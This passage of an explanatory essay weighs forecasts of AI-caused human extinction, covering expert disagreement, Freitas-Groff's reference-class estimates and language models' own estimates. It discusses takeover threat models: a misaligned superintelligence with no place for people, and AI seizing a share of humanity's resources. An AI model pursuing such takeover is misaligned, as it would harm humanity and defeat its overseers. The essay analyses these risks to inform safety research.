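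Four of the disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, stemmed from their forecasts of how fast AI will improve. The premises in the calculations above overlap in the same way, since one assumption about speed can change someone's view of several of them at once. Those differences compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Six premises at 95% each give a combined probability of 74%, while six at 30% give less than 0.1%.

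The pessimists most often described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for people. Optimists more often said that superintelligence has no credible near-term path, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it doesn't evolve. Koçak and her colleagues sum this up as a dispute over whether AI is an artefact its makers can predict or a process they can't keep up with.

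Speakers might have left their values unsaid, and the study relied on language models to fill in missing premises. But Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project in which experts from both sides argued for months and ended up little closer to agreement. That project also traced their disagreement to forecasts and beliefs about causes, so more discussion may not help much until there is new evidence.

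### Has anything comparable happened before?

Good forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and check how often the outcome occurred. No superintelligence has existed, so there is no obvious class to use. Freitas-Groff tried several in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*.

One class is new inventions that seemed threatening at the time. None has caused human extinction, but a short record can't show that the chance is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction, which after *n* inventions and no extinctions gives

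0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1).

If ten past inventions count as threatening, the estimated chance that the next one causes human extinction is 4.5%. If eighty count, it is 0.6%. The count depends on a judgment about whether to include inventions such as the steam engine and the telephone. An equally respectable correction, 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of inventions counted, raises the 4.5% to 8.3%. These choices largely determine the estimate because the record contains no human extinctions, and it couldn't contain any because nobody would be left to compile it.

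Another class is the arrival of a much more intelligent species. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of other species this drives to extinction go as high as 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. The class of recognised threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas, gives an extinction risk of at most 0.056% over fifty years. Combining all the estimates in different ways, he puts the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

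Critics call this "reference-class tennis". One side cites the mammoths, the other responds with the telephone, and they are soon arguing about AI itself again. Yudkowsky also complains that people appeal to past cases to end a conversation. Freitas-Groff replies that past cases should begin one, and that the exercise at least shows what a person has to believe to reach a high estimate. By his figures, they mostly have to accept the comparison with animals.

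That reply seems right, but one of his results holds up better than the rest. He estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have, with averages of 16–26%. His averages for the probability of extinction are 0.03–4%, though a probability isn't exactly comparable with a share of resources. Still, most of his classes contain much more precedent for a powerful newcomer taking over resources than for it killing everyone who had them.

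### How much can the numbers bear?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way they can check a weather forecaster's probabilities, by comparing them with what happened over many days. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with answers within a year or so, and nothing shows that their skill carries over to forecasts for 2100. AI researchers know how the systems work, but that gives them no special knowledge of how governments would react or what it takes to kill eight billion people.

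Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in this field read each other's numbers. An extreme example is Kauk's study, in which 241 language models answered Grace's question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed far more closely than the researchers did, but 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters, so they were probably repeating what people had written.

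These figures don't establish whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%. They are better evidence against estimates as extreme as 0.01% or 99%, which require certainty about questions that well-informed people have studied closely and still disagree on. A single estimate is most useful when it is published with the calculation behind it, because readers can then change one input and see how the result changes.

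How precise an estimate people need depends on what they are deciding. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, applied to today's population, equals an average of about 30 million deaths, which is enough to justify a great deal of safety research. A worldwide halt to superintelligence would give up or delay whatever good it might do, so for that decision it matters much more whether the true figure is nearer 0.4% or 90%.
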